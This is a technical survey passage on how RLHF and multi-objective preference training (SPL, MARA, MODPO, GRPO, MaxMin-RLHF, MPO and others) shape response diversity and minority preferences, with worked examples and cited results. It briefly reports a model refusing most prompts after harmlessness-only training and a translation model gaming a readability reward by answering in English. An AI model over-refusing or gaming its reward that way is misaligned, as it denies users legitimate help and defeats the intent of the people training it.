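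They also tested a popular explanation, that RLHF makes responses less varied because it uses the "reverse" KL divergence, which averages over the policy's responses. On this view, the "forward" kind, which averages over the reference model's responses, would preserve variety. The optimum under the forward penalty is β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example, if we trained on signal 1 at β = 0.1, A would still get most of the probability under the forward penalty, with 89% for A, 8% for C and 3% for B, though this is more varied than the reverse penalty's 98.2% for A, 1.8% for C and almost nothing for B. GX-Chen and colleagues show that either penalty can produce a varied or a concentrated policy, depending mainly on β and on the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities.

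The paper's appendix derives the optimum for a KL penalty plus an entropy bonus of weight η, which is the SPL optimum with α = β + η. The entropy bonus reduces the effect of reward differences for bad responses as well as good ones. If the policy trains only on signal 1 with α = 1, B still makes up 18% of the responses despite a score of zero.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ for a good response and picks an anchor z, usually the good response that the reference model finds likeliest. Every response above the threshold then gets the reward

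r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

In the formula for the optimum, the reference probability of y cancels, so all good responses become equally likely. In the running example with signal 1, a threshold of 0.5 and A as the anchor, A and C get about 50% each and B gets 0.002%. MARA gives both responses in a split vote equal shares if both pass the threshold, whether the vote was 80–20 or 70–30. If only the majority's response passes, the minority's stays as rare as before.

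The researchers tested MARA by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, mostly 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Many of the MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. In an open-ended chat test with a smaller model, the two versions of MARA averaged 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of response per prompt, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 for two standard algorithms. Measured by embeddings, however, MARA's responses were no more varied than those of the standard algorithms.

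With equal rewards, the optimal policy only preserves the model's initial preference for 1 over 2, so it does not explain why ordinary runs dropped one number altogether. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, offers an explanation that applies when rewards are either 0 or 1. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, which keeps the variety of those answers. But a real network may only be able to approximate that policy. In Dymetman's five-response example, one approximation stays close to the ideal policy but is correct 93% of the time, while another puts 88% of its probability on one answer and is correct 98% of the time. When β is small enough, the second scores higher on the training objective.

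This mechanism matters most when several responses tie for the top score. Pooled votes rarely produce exact ties, so the ideal policy already collapses by amplifying small leads. Actual training may also miss that policy, since *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that several common ways of coding the KL penalty do not optimise the intended objective.

### Diversity, mathematics and calibration

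For the main test of SPL, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about which responses are more helpful or more harmful. They kept β at 0.1, varied α/β from 1 to 11, and drew 16 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts. They measured diversity by embedding distance and by a language model's ratings of how much the responses differed in logic and in content. They measured quality by win rates against an older GPT-4 model on 500 difficult queries, scores from a separately trained reward model, and likelihood under the reference model.

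SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature on all nine combinations of a diversity measure and a quality measure. It did better than DPO with samplers that exclude unlikely words (top-p, top-k and min-p) on six. More diversity still lowered quality, but SPL's responses remained mostly readable at settings far above those at which ordinary temperature produced nonsense.

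A second experiment tested whether variety helps a model that gets many attempts at a problem. The team trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 solutions to each of 400 math problems (200 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 200 from the harder MATH set). The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct solution.

| Problems | DPO | DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
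|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, easy | 92.8 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 86.1 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

SPL helped only on hard problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^N. With 128 attempts, increasing s from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of solving a problem from 47% to 72%, while lowering s from 40% to 30% makes almost no difference. Of DPO's 128 solutions, 30% to 40% repeated earlier ones. SPL produced 17% more unique solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

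SPL's gains are sensitive to the setting. On hard GSM8K problems, raising α/β from 1.1 to 1.2 moved SPL from well above DPO to below it. On hard MATH problems, SPL led the best DPO variant by 1.3 points, which is fewer than three problems even if all 200 were hard. When both methods used min-p sampling, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on the hard MATH problems.

These results also provide little evidence about split votes. At α/β = 1.1, the setting with the largest gain, the formula still turns an 80–20 vote into a 99.9997% probability for the majority's choice. The gain more likely comes from solutions with nearly equal rewards, because a slightly higher temperature can spread probability among them without restoring any minority preference.

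A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. On two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model more overconfident than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. SPL at higher global temperatures was better calibrated than the supervised fine-tuned model, and at temperatures slightly above 1 it was also more accurate than DPO.

The team also collected 32 responses to each of 60 statements from a political questionnaire and had a language model rate how strongly each response agreed. At α/β = 2, SPL's answers varied more than DPO's. They varied about as much as DPO's did at a sampling temperature of 1.4, and were more coherent. But none of these experiments compared the share of a model's responses expressing each view with the share of a real population holding it. Proportional representation therefore follows from the formula but has not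 yet been shown in a trained model.

### Noise or real disagreement

Proportional shares are desirable only if a split vote reflects different preferences. If everyone prefers y but one rater in five clicks the wrong button, the vote is still 80–20, and a policy with α = 1 gives the worse response a fifth of the time. Ordinary RLHF does better here because its exponent acts like a majority vote and removes the errors.

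Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best between α = β and α = 1. They suggest noise as one reason, citing a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF. That figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its paid raters, so it does not measure how often the raters disagreed with one another. The comparison also covered only about 320 examples, and Bai, Jones and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

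Even if correct, the 37% figure would not show that raters have different preferences, because two people with identical preferences would disagree that often if each made independent mistakes on about a quarter of the pairs. One way to distinguish mistakes from differences in preference is to ask the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in two datasets where one person had rated very similar items. In PluriHarms, which collects ratings of how harmful requests are, 36% of such pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a set of rated conversations, the figure was 20% over all pairs but 56% for the median rater, which suggests that a few people supplied many of the consistent pairs.

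PRISM also contained 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of these cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 32%, people seemed to have formed their opinions on the spot. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show what share of all ratings is noise.

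A high exponent removes errors only if most votes are right, and the errors may be unevenly spread. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. If the inconsistent raters were mistaken on those requests, ordinary RLHF would amplify the wrong verdict.

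Other evidence points to real differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of responses. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. From a sample of these, the researchers concluded that more than 75% of disagreements involved factors such as style, complexity or an ambiguous request. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. The split between readers who want brief answers and those who want exhaustive ones is therefore realistic.

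Since both kinds of disagreement occur, no single value of α suits every prompt. Proportional shares make sense when readers want different lengths, while strongly favouring the majority makes sense when some raters have missed a factual error. The pooled reward model does little to distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual vote.

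This also weakens the theorem's first step, which assumes that the reward model recovers the share p. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on their helpfulness data predicted choices with accurate probabilities. But a model can be accurate on average and still overstate the majority on contested pairs and understate it on clear ones. If it treats an even split as a 75–25 majority, SPL will give one of the two responses a quarter of the probability instead of half, even at α = 1.

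Zhang and colleagues had more success separating contested pairs from agreed ones with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. It scored 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers who want to preserve disagreement may therefore need to represent it in the reward model before choosing how much entropy to add to the policy.

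## Weighted sums: several reward models added into one score

A pooled reward model merges raters' disagreements before policy training begins. To keep different aims separate until then, developers fit one reward model to each, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They then usually train one policy on a weighted sum of the scores, with fixed weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) calls this method, linear scalarisation, the most common in multi-objective learning.

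Applied to RLHF, this gives multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF. With two signals and weights w₁ and w₂, the policy maximises

(average of w₁ · r₁(y) + w₂ · r₂(y) over the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer can repeat the training with different weights on the reward models and offer each user the resulting model that suits them. Responses then vary between models, but one model's responses to the same prompt may not vary much.

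### Why the sum is a single objective

Once the weights are fixed, the sum s(y) = w₁ · r₁(y) + w₂ · r₂(y) gives each response a single score. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) therefore treats this case as ordinary reinforcement learning on the summed reward. The formula for the best policy stays the same, with s(y) in place of r(y).

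Without the KL penalty, always giving the top-scoring response is optimal for a weighted sum, as it is for any single reward. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that even if several responses tie for the top score, putting all the probability on one of them is still optimal.

Combining the scores with a nonlinear formula doesn't change this. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal policy with no randomness exists whenever a fixed function, linear or not, turns each response's reward vector into a number before averaging. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested redrawing the weights at random during training. This also leaves the training objective unchanged if the policy cannot see the weights, because a response's expected score under random weights equals its score under the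 average weights.

### The running example with equal weights

With equal weights, A and B score 0.5 each and C scores 0.6. Without a penalty, only C remains. With β = 0.1, the factors are exp(5) ≈ 148 for A and B and exp(6) ≈ 403 for C. The table compares this case with some variations, all at β = 0.1.

| Training reward | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 alone | 98.2% | 0.004% | 1.8% | 0.09 |
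| Equal weights | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% | 0.98 |
| Equal weights, C scores (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8% | 1.8% | 96.5% | 0.18 |
| Equal weights, signal 2 the exact opposite of signal 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| Weights 0.6 and 0.4, signal 2 the exact opposite of signal 1 | 63.1% | 8.5% | 28.4% | 0.86 |

The entropy in the second row is close to the reference model's 1.10 because averaging has shrunk the gaps between responses, so it is not clearly a success for competing signals. A leads C by 0.4 on signal 1 and trails it by 0.6 on signal 2, so it ends up only 0.1 behind. If the developer adds the scores instead of averaging them, every gap doubles, which has the same effect as halving β, and C's share rises to 78.7%.

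The gaps shrink more when the correlation ρ between the signals is lower. If two equally weighted signals have the same standard deviation across responses, the standard deviation of their average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times as large. This factor is 1 when the signals agree perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 0 when they are exact opposites.

But a good compromise response can remove the effect even when the signals mostly disagree. In the third row, the correlation between the two signals over the three responses is still −0.65, yet C has 96.5% of the probability. A language model can write very many responses to most prompts, so one of them will often score well on both signals.

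The exact opposites in the last two rows show why conflict is hard to distinguish from weaker training. Suppose signal 2 gives every response 1 minus its score on signal 1, so C scores (0.6, 0.4). With equal weights, the signals cancel, every response scores 0.5, and the policy stays at the reference model. With a weight w above 0.5 on signal 1, the sum is (2w − 1) · r₁(y) plus a constant. The best policy is then the same one that signal 1 alone would produce with a penalty of β/(2w − 1). At w = 0.6, the second signal only makes the penalty five times as strong, so no test of the finished model could reveal that there had been two signals. The section on ROSA covers this case in a trained policy, in its experiment on opposed rewards.

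Even when the signals are not exact opposites, a developer could get as much variety by training on only one of them with a stronger penalty. Training on signal 1 alone with β = 1 gives an entropy of 1.02 and a reward-space diversity of 0.80, compared with 0.98 and 0.67 for the equal-weights policy in the table. Researchers would therefore have to compare a model trained on both signals with a single-signal model trained under a stronger penalty before crediting the conflict with preserving variety.

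Training on a weighted sum can also make the policy worse on one of the summed signals. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) relates each signal's progress in a small training step to the covariance between that signal and the total over the policy's current responses. In the original example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, signal 2 has a negative covariance with the total at the start. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives A and C 46.8% each and B 6.3%. The average score on signal 1 rises from 0.53 to 0.75, but the average on signal 2 falls from 0.53 to 0.34.

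### MODPO: the same optimum without reinforcement learning

MORLHF needs a new reinforcement learning run for every set of weights. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative, Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO). Like DPO, it starts by turning round the formula for the optimum, so that w₁ · r₁(y) + w₂ · r₂(y) equals β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that all responses share. Suppose the developer has recorded choices for signal 1 and a reward model for signal 2. Solving for r₁ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

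−log σ((β/w₁) · x − (w₂/w₁) · (r₂(y_w) − r₂(y_l))),

where x = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)). The last part is a margin. It reduces the preference that the policy has to learn when the response that won on signal 1 did worse on signal 2.

In the running example, readers judging by signal 1 prefer A to C with a lead of 0.4, while signal 2 scores A 0.6 below C. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the best fit satisfies 0.2x + 0.6 = 0.4, so x = −1. The policy therefore makes C about 2.7 times as likely as A, even though readers chose A over C more often in the recorded comparisons. This matches the ratio of 57.6% to 21.2% in the table, as expected, because Zhou and colleagues proved that MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum.

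They tested MODPO on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on long answers to factual questions. On BeaverTails, they trained models at six weightings and plotted each model's average helpfulness and harmlessness scores. With simulated preference labels, MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as MORLHF's, and training one model took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF. With real labels, they measured win rates against the reference model, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

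They also measured each model's KL divergence from the reference model, but not how much its responses to one prompt varied. KL is a poor substitute because it rises both when a policy repeats itself and when it writes varied text that the reference model would rarely produce. Zhou and colleagues describe the penalty as crucial for keeping responses diverse, but they did not test this.

### GRPO: normalisation can undo the shrinking

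More recent work often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from the developers of the DeepSeek models. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each one an advantage,

A_i = (s(y_i) − group mean of s) / (group standard deviation of s).

GRPO changes the model's parameters in the direction of the sum of A_i · ∇log π(y_i), which makes responses with above-average scores more likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers with several rewards generally add them up and apply GRPO to the total.

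Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, added scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety with equal weights. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses, using groups of four responses and no KL penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.655 to 0.756, and its safety score from 0.62 to 0.82. Three annotators compared its responses with the original model's on 100 prompts and preferred the trained model's in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%.

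The team reported these gains "without any sign of mode collapse", but they only looked over the outputs and did not measure their variety. They also raised the sampling temperature during training to maintain diversity. Without a penalty, the optimum for each prompt is a single response, so any remaining variety came from stopping early or from the algorithm's limits, not from having four scores.

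Another test suggested that separate scores helped with balance. When the team trained the smallest model on a reward model that predicted only the combined score, safety reached 0.72 but meaningfulness fell by 0.02. Perfect reward models would have given the same total either way, so this difference must come from prediction errors or chance variation between runs.

GRPO's normalisation can restore the gaps that conflict had shrunk. Take a group with one each of A, B and C, whose combined scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Their standard deviation is 0.047, so the advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. The advantages would be the same if C led by 0.001 or by 100. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a KL penalty weaker relative to the rewards. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.047, a nominal β of 0.1 would act like one of about 0.005, and C would get almost all the probability instead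 of 57.6%.

Exactly opposite rewards also no longer cancel reliably. In theory, every response has the same total, so there is no update. But if a small error raises one response's total from 0.5 to 0.501, GRPO gives that response the full advantage of 1.41. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem, in which negative covariance between rewards can shrink the denominator towards zero and turn noise into large advantages.

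A plain sum has another weakness under GRPO, which is that the reward with the widest range of scores dominates. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model got a near-perfect readability score by answering in simple English, with no Japanese characters at all. Their solution is to normalise each reward within the group before adding:

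A_i = Σ_k (r_k(y_i) − group mean of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k).

With this change, accuracy was 0.66 and readability was 0.69. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

Liu and colleagues' GDPO also normalises each reward separately, then rescales the totals over the whole training batch. They designed it to preserve information that GRPO loses. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one response fails both. Under GRPO, the other response gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or two. Under GDPO, it gets 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both, before the final rescaling. In mathematics training with rewards for correctness and length, GDPO improved accuracy on AIME, a competition for school students, by up to 6.3% over GRPO. *BalCapRL* (2026)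 proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising them discards all information about trade-offs except the total.

Keeping that information makes learning more accurate but does not preserve A and B. In the running example, separate normalisation gives A and B −0.16 each and C +0.32, so training still pushes towards C, though less than under GRPO. With GDPO's rescaling over the batch, prompts where the signals conflict also have less influence than prompts where they agree.

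### Balancing gradients instead of rewards

Some researchers leave the rewards separate and combine the gradients, meaning the directions in which each signal would change the model's parameters. The basic method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), takes the gradients g₁, …, g_n and finds non-negative weights α₁, …, α_n, summing to one, that minimise

‖α₁g₁ + … + α_n g_n‖².

It then moves the parameters along α₁g₁ + … + αₙgₙ. Either this step improves every objective, or the sum is zero and no small step can improve them all.

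Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, found two problems with this. MGDA improves all objectives at the same rate, even if one is already nearly optimal, and it ignores the user's priorities. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by a power of its length before solving for the weights. A variant called P-GAPO skips that calculation and uses the preference vector λ directly:

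θ ← θ + η · (λ₁g₁/‖g₁‖ + … + λ_n g_n/‖g_n‖),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and η for the step size. The team trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the same reward models to score the results.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 |
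| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, dividing by gradient length | 7.48 | 7.92 |

The model trained on harmlessness alone refused most prompts. GAPO avoided that and scored well on both aims. P-GAPO also beat MORLHF in most cases with fairly balanced weights, though MORLHF was slightly better when one aim had most of the weight.

These averages don't show whether the model varies its responses. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on each signal, and so does one that always gives the same response with scores of (0.5, 0.5). Every Pareto front drawn from average scores has this limitation.

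Moving towards the Pareto front can reduce variety. A policy that always answers C averages 0.6 on both signals, so it beats the even mix of A and B. Without a KL penalty, any method that reaches the front must therefore move away from that mix. Mixtures of A and C are on the front, but so are A alone and C alone, and Pareto optimality doesn't favor the mixtures. Starting from the reference model, MGDA and GAPO would both weight the two gradients equally in this example, which would raise C's probability and lower A's and B's.

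RACO, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, introduced, applies a similar idea to DPO. Each signal i has its own recorded choices, its own DPO loss and a gradient g_i of that loss. At every step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + … + w_n g_n.
2. It finds non-negative weights p, summing to one, that minimise G · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖, where G = p₁g₁ + … + p_n g_n and c is a constant below 1. This gives more weight to objectives that g₀ would neglect.
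3. It reduces any p_i that exceeds the user's weight w_i to w_i, and recomputes G.
4. It updates the parameters by θ ← θ − η · (g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G/‖G‖), leaving out the correction if G is zero.

The third step prevents the correction from overriding the user's priorities. Chen and colleagues proved that any point the algorithm converges to is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning that the gradient of that loss is zero there. So RACO may follow a better path during training than the plain weighted sum, but it is designed to reach the same kind of point.

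That destination is closely related to the split vote. If signal 1 prefers y to y′ and signal 2 prefers y′ to y, the weighted loss on this pair is

−w₁ · log σ(d) − w₂ · log σ(−d),

where d is β times the difference between log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)). It has the same form as the loss for pooled raters, with the weight w₁ in place of the vote share, and its minimum is at d = log(w₁/w₂). At β = 0.1, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore produce odds of about a million to one, just as an 80–20 vote does. With equal weights, the policy keeps the reference model's ratio. A network that learns from thousands of pairs at once won't fit each one exactly, but the pull is in this direction.

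Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, with human judgements of quality as one signal and brevity as the other. The two signals conflicted in 60% of the 92,858 pairs of summaries. RACO had the best trade-off of the three methods tested. With unequal weights, it usually improved both quality and brevity, while the other methods improved only the one with more weight.

They measured this trade-off by averaging σ(log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)) over recorded pairs for each signal. On a pair where the signals disagree, the two values add up to one, so the policy can't gain on both. If both averages rise, the gain must come from pairs where quality and brevity agree. RACO's advantage on this test therefore shows that it learned more from pairs where the signals agree, but it is little evidence of whether RACO preserved both sides of a conflict.

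With equal weights and GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons on BeaverTails, depending on the model and the rival method. Its main experiments, like those for MODPO and GAPO, measured scores, win rates and Pareto fronts, but not how much responses to the same prompt varied.

### Treating conflict as a fault in the data

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, tried to remove the conflict between signals. They first measured its effect by building training sets of equal size in which the signals disagreed on 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs. They trained models on these sets with MODPO and with DPO soups, which trains one model per signal and averages their parameters. Models trained on sets with more conflict scored lower on both aims. At 90%, the DPO soups models scored only slightly higher than the untrained model.

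This is roughly what we would expect if the two objectives cancel out. On a conflicting pair, the two DPO losses have opposite gradients, but only while the policy matches the reference model on that pair. (The team describes the losses themselves as exact opposites, which isn't quite right, since both are positive.) If the policy moves away from the reference model, the equally weighted loss pulls it back. Contradictory labels therefore act as an extra penalty for leaving the reference model, which may preserve variety but also prevents the model from learning either aim.

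The team's method, SIPO, resolves a conflict between two responses by having the model write a third that beats both on every signal. It samples candidates under several preference vectors, has the model criticise and rewrite them, and keeps only those that the trained models score above both originals. It then runs DPO again with the new response as the winner over each of the old ones. The paper calls these responses Pareto-optimal, but the usual definition doesn't require a response to beat both originals on every signal. In the running example, C would not qualify as a replacement for A and B, because it scores below A on signal 1 and below B on signal 2.

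Suppose SIPO found a response D that scored 1.1 on both signals. With equal weights and β = 0.1, D would get 98.8% of the probability, and A, B and C would share the other 1.2%. Readers who care only about these two scores would lose nothing. But on a request for a poem or a joke, where the signals miss much of what makes responses different, the model would lose most of its variety.

SIPO raised average scores on BeaverTails by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness over the baselines. Its new responses there were much more harmless than the originals but scored 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the responses that had won on that signal. The main experiments did not measure how much responses to the same prompt varied. In the paper's earlier test, however, changing the weights generally moved the models' scores over a narrower range when the data contained less conflict, so users had less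 choice between a more helpful model and a more harmless one.

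## Worst-off groups and games: MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning

A weighted sum gives each response a single score, so without a KL penalty a policy can maximise its expected score by always giving the highest-scoring response. A mixture of responses can do better only if the objective depends on the policy's responses taken together. For example, a developer could average each signal over all the policy's responses and maximise the lower of the two averages. In the running example, always answering A gives averages of 1 and 0, and always answering B gives 0 and 1, so both policies score 0. Giving each answer half the time scores 0.5.

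### MaxMin-RLHF: training for the least satisfied group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed an objective of this kind. They assume that raters belong to groups with different preferences, and that a pooled dataset averages those preferences in proportion to each group's size. For reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, they prove that

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η_u) / (4D).

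Here φ stands for the parameters of the pooled reward model and φ_u for those of a model that fits group u. Group u's share of the raters is η_u, and D limits the size of the features. ε is positive when group u's choices differ more from those of some comparison group than any other group's choices do. The pooled model therefore misrepresents a group more if the group is small or unusual.

From this they derive a lower bound on the "alignment gap", which is how much worse group u fares under the pooled policy than under a policy trained for it alone. They call this an impossibility result for training on a single reward, but a model trained on several rewards has a gap too. In the running example, readers who want brevity and readers who want detail would each get an average of 1 from a model trained for their group alone. A single model serving both groups can guarantee the less satisfied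 one at most 0.6. The theorem is a good argument against treating the majority's preferences as everyone's, but it doesn't show that more reward models would satisfy everyone.

MaxMin-RLHF maximises

(lowest group average of r_u(y) over the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Developers rarely know which rater belongs to which group, so the method works this out from the data:

1. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices.
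2. It refits each reward model to its own raters' choices, then repeats both steps until the assignments settle. This is a form of expectation-maximisation.
3. During policy training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and takes a reinforcement learning step on that group's reward.

The first two steps need several choices from each rater, and tastes that carry over from one prompt to the next.

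### The experiments with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. In their simulated data, 80% of raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. The MaxMin-RLHF model wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

However, the two groups' preferences hardly conflicted. The majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so a short positive review satisfied both groups. Such a review is like a version of C that scores close to 1 on both signals, and a policy that wrote only short positive reviews would do very well.

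The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups. With 30 training users from each group, expectation-maximisation put every user in the right group after four rounds. A single reward model did much worse for the second group once its members were outnumbered:

| Ratio of group 1 to group 2 | Accuracy on group 1's choices | Accuracy on group 2's choices |
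|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less well than a coin toss would.

The team then trained policies for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare their responses with the original model's on 50 prompts. MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences, while the policy trained on the 10:1 pooled reward won 45% to 46%. The majority did no worse under MaxMin-RLHF, with win rates of 55% to 58%, compared with 54% to 56% under the pooled reward.

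But the users in the team's original data were evenly divided, so the fairest comparison is with the pooled reward at 1:1. In that comparison, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the second group was only 2 to 8 points, or one to four prompts out of 50. Much of the larger difference comes from the imbalance in the pooled data, which a developer who knew the groups could correct by reweighting.

### When the max-min optimum is a mixture

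A policy that scores higher than the original model with both groups may give each group its favourite response part of the time, or it may always give the same compromise. In the running example, this depends on how highly the groups score the compromise, C. Without a KL penalty, if the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the groups' average scores are a + 0.6c and b + 0.6c. These add up to a + b + 1.2c, which is at most 1.2, so the lower average is at most 0.6, and the policy reaches that only by always giving C. If C scores (0.4, 0.4) instead, the sum is at most 1 and the lower average at most 0.5, and the best policy gives A and B half the time each.

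The max-min objective thus keeps both favourites only when alternating between them is better than the compromise. An equally weighted sum would also score C, at (0.4, 0.4), below the even mix, but it would score A alone the same as the mix.

Even then, the responses to a single prompt may not vary. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over prompts as well as responses, so a model could satisfy both groups equally by always answering A to half the prompts and B to the other half. Without a penalty, the problem is a linear programme, in which each additional group adds one constraint and so requires at most one additional response. With two groups and a finite set of prompts, there is therefore an optimal policy that randomises on at most one prompt.

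The objective also depends on the offset between the two signals' scores, which preference data cannot determine. Subtracting 1 from every score on signal 2 does not change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions, but signal 2 would then have the lower average under every policy, so the best policy would always produce B.

### MPO: max-min as a weighted sum with chosen weights

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, remove this dependence by subtracting from each reward

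β · log(average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's responses).

Adding a constant to a reward raises this quantity by the same constant, so the two cancel. Wang and colleagues then prove that the best max-min policy under a KL penalty is a weighted product of the policies trained on each signal alone:

π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^λ₁ · π₂(y)^λ₂ · … · π_K(y)^λ_K.

The weights λ are non-negative and sum to one. The proof uses a minimax theorem to swap the order of the two optimisations, so the problem becomes finding the weights that make the best achievable total as low as possible. For any fixed weights, the product is the optimum of the corresponding weighted sum. Max-min training with a KL penalty is therefore weighted-sum training in which the algorithm chooses the weights.

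In the running example the weights are equal by symmetry, so at β = 0.1 the result is the equal-weights policy of the previous section. One single-signal policy almost never gives A and the other almost never gives B, so C dominates the equal-weights policy even though both single-signal policies rarely give it. If C instead scores 0.4 on each signal, A and B get about 42% each and C gets 16%.

The choice of weights matters more when the reference model strongly favors one response. Suppose A and B are the only responses, and the reference model gives A 90% of the time. Under an equally weighted sum, their total rewards are equal, so the policy stays at 90–10. Max-min training at β = 0.1 shifts the weights to 0.39 and 0.61, which brings the policy to 50–50. Here, conflicting signals make a rare response more common.

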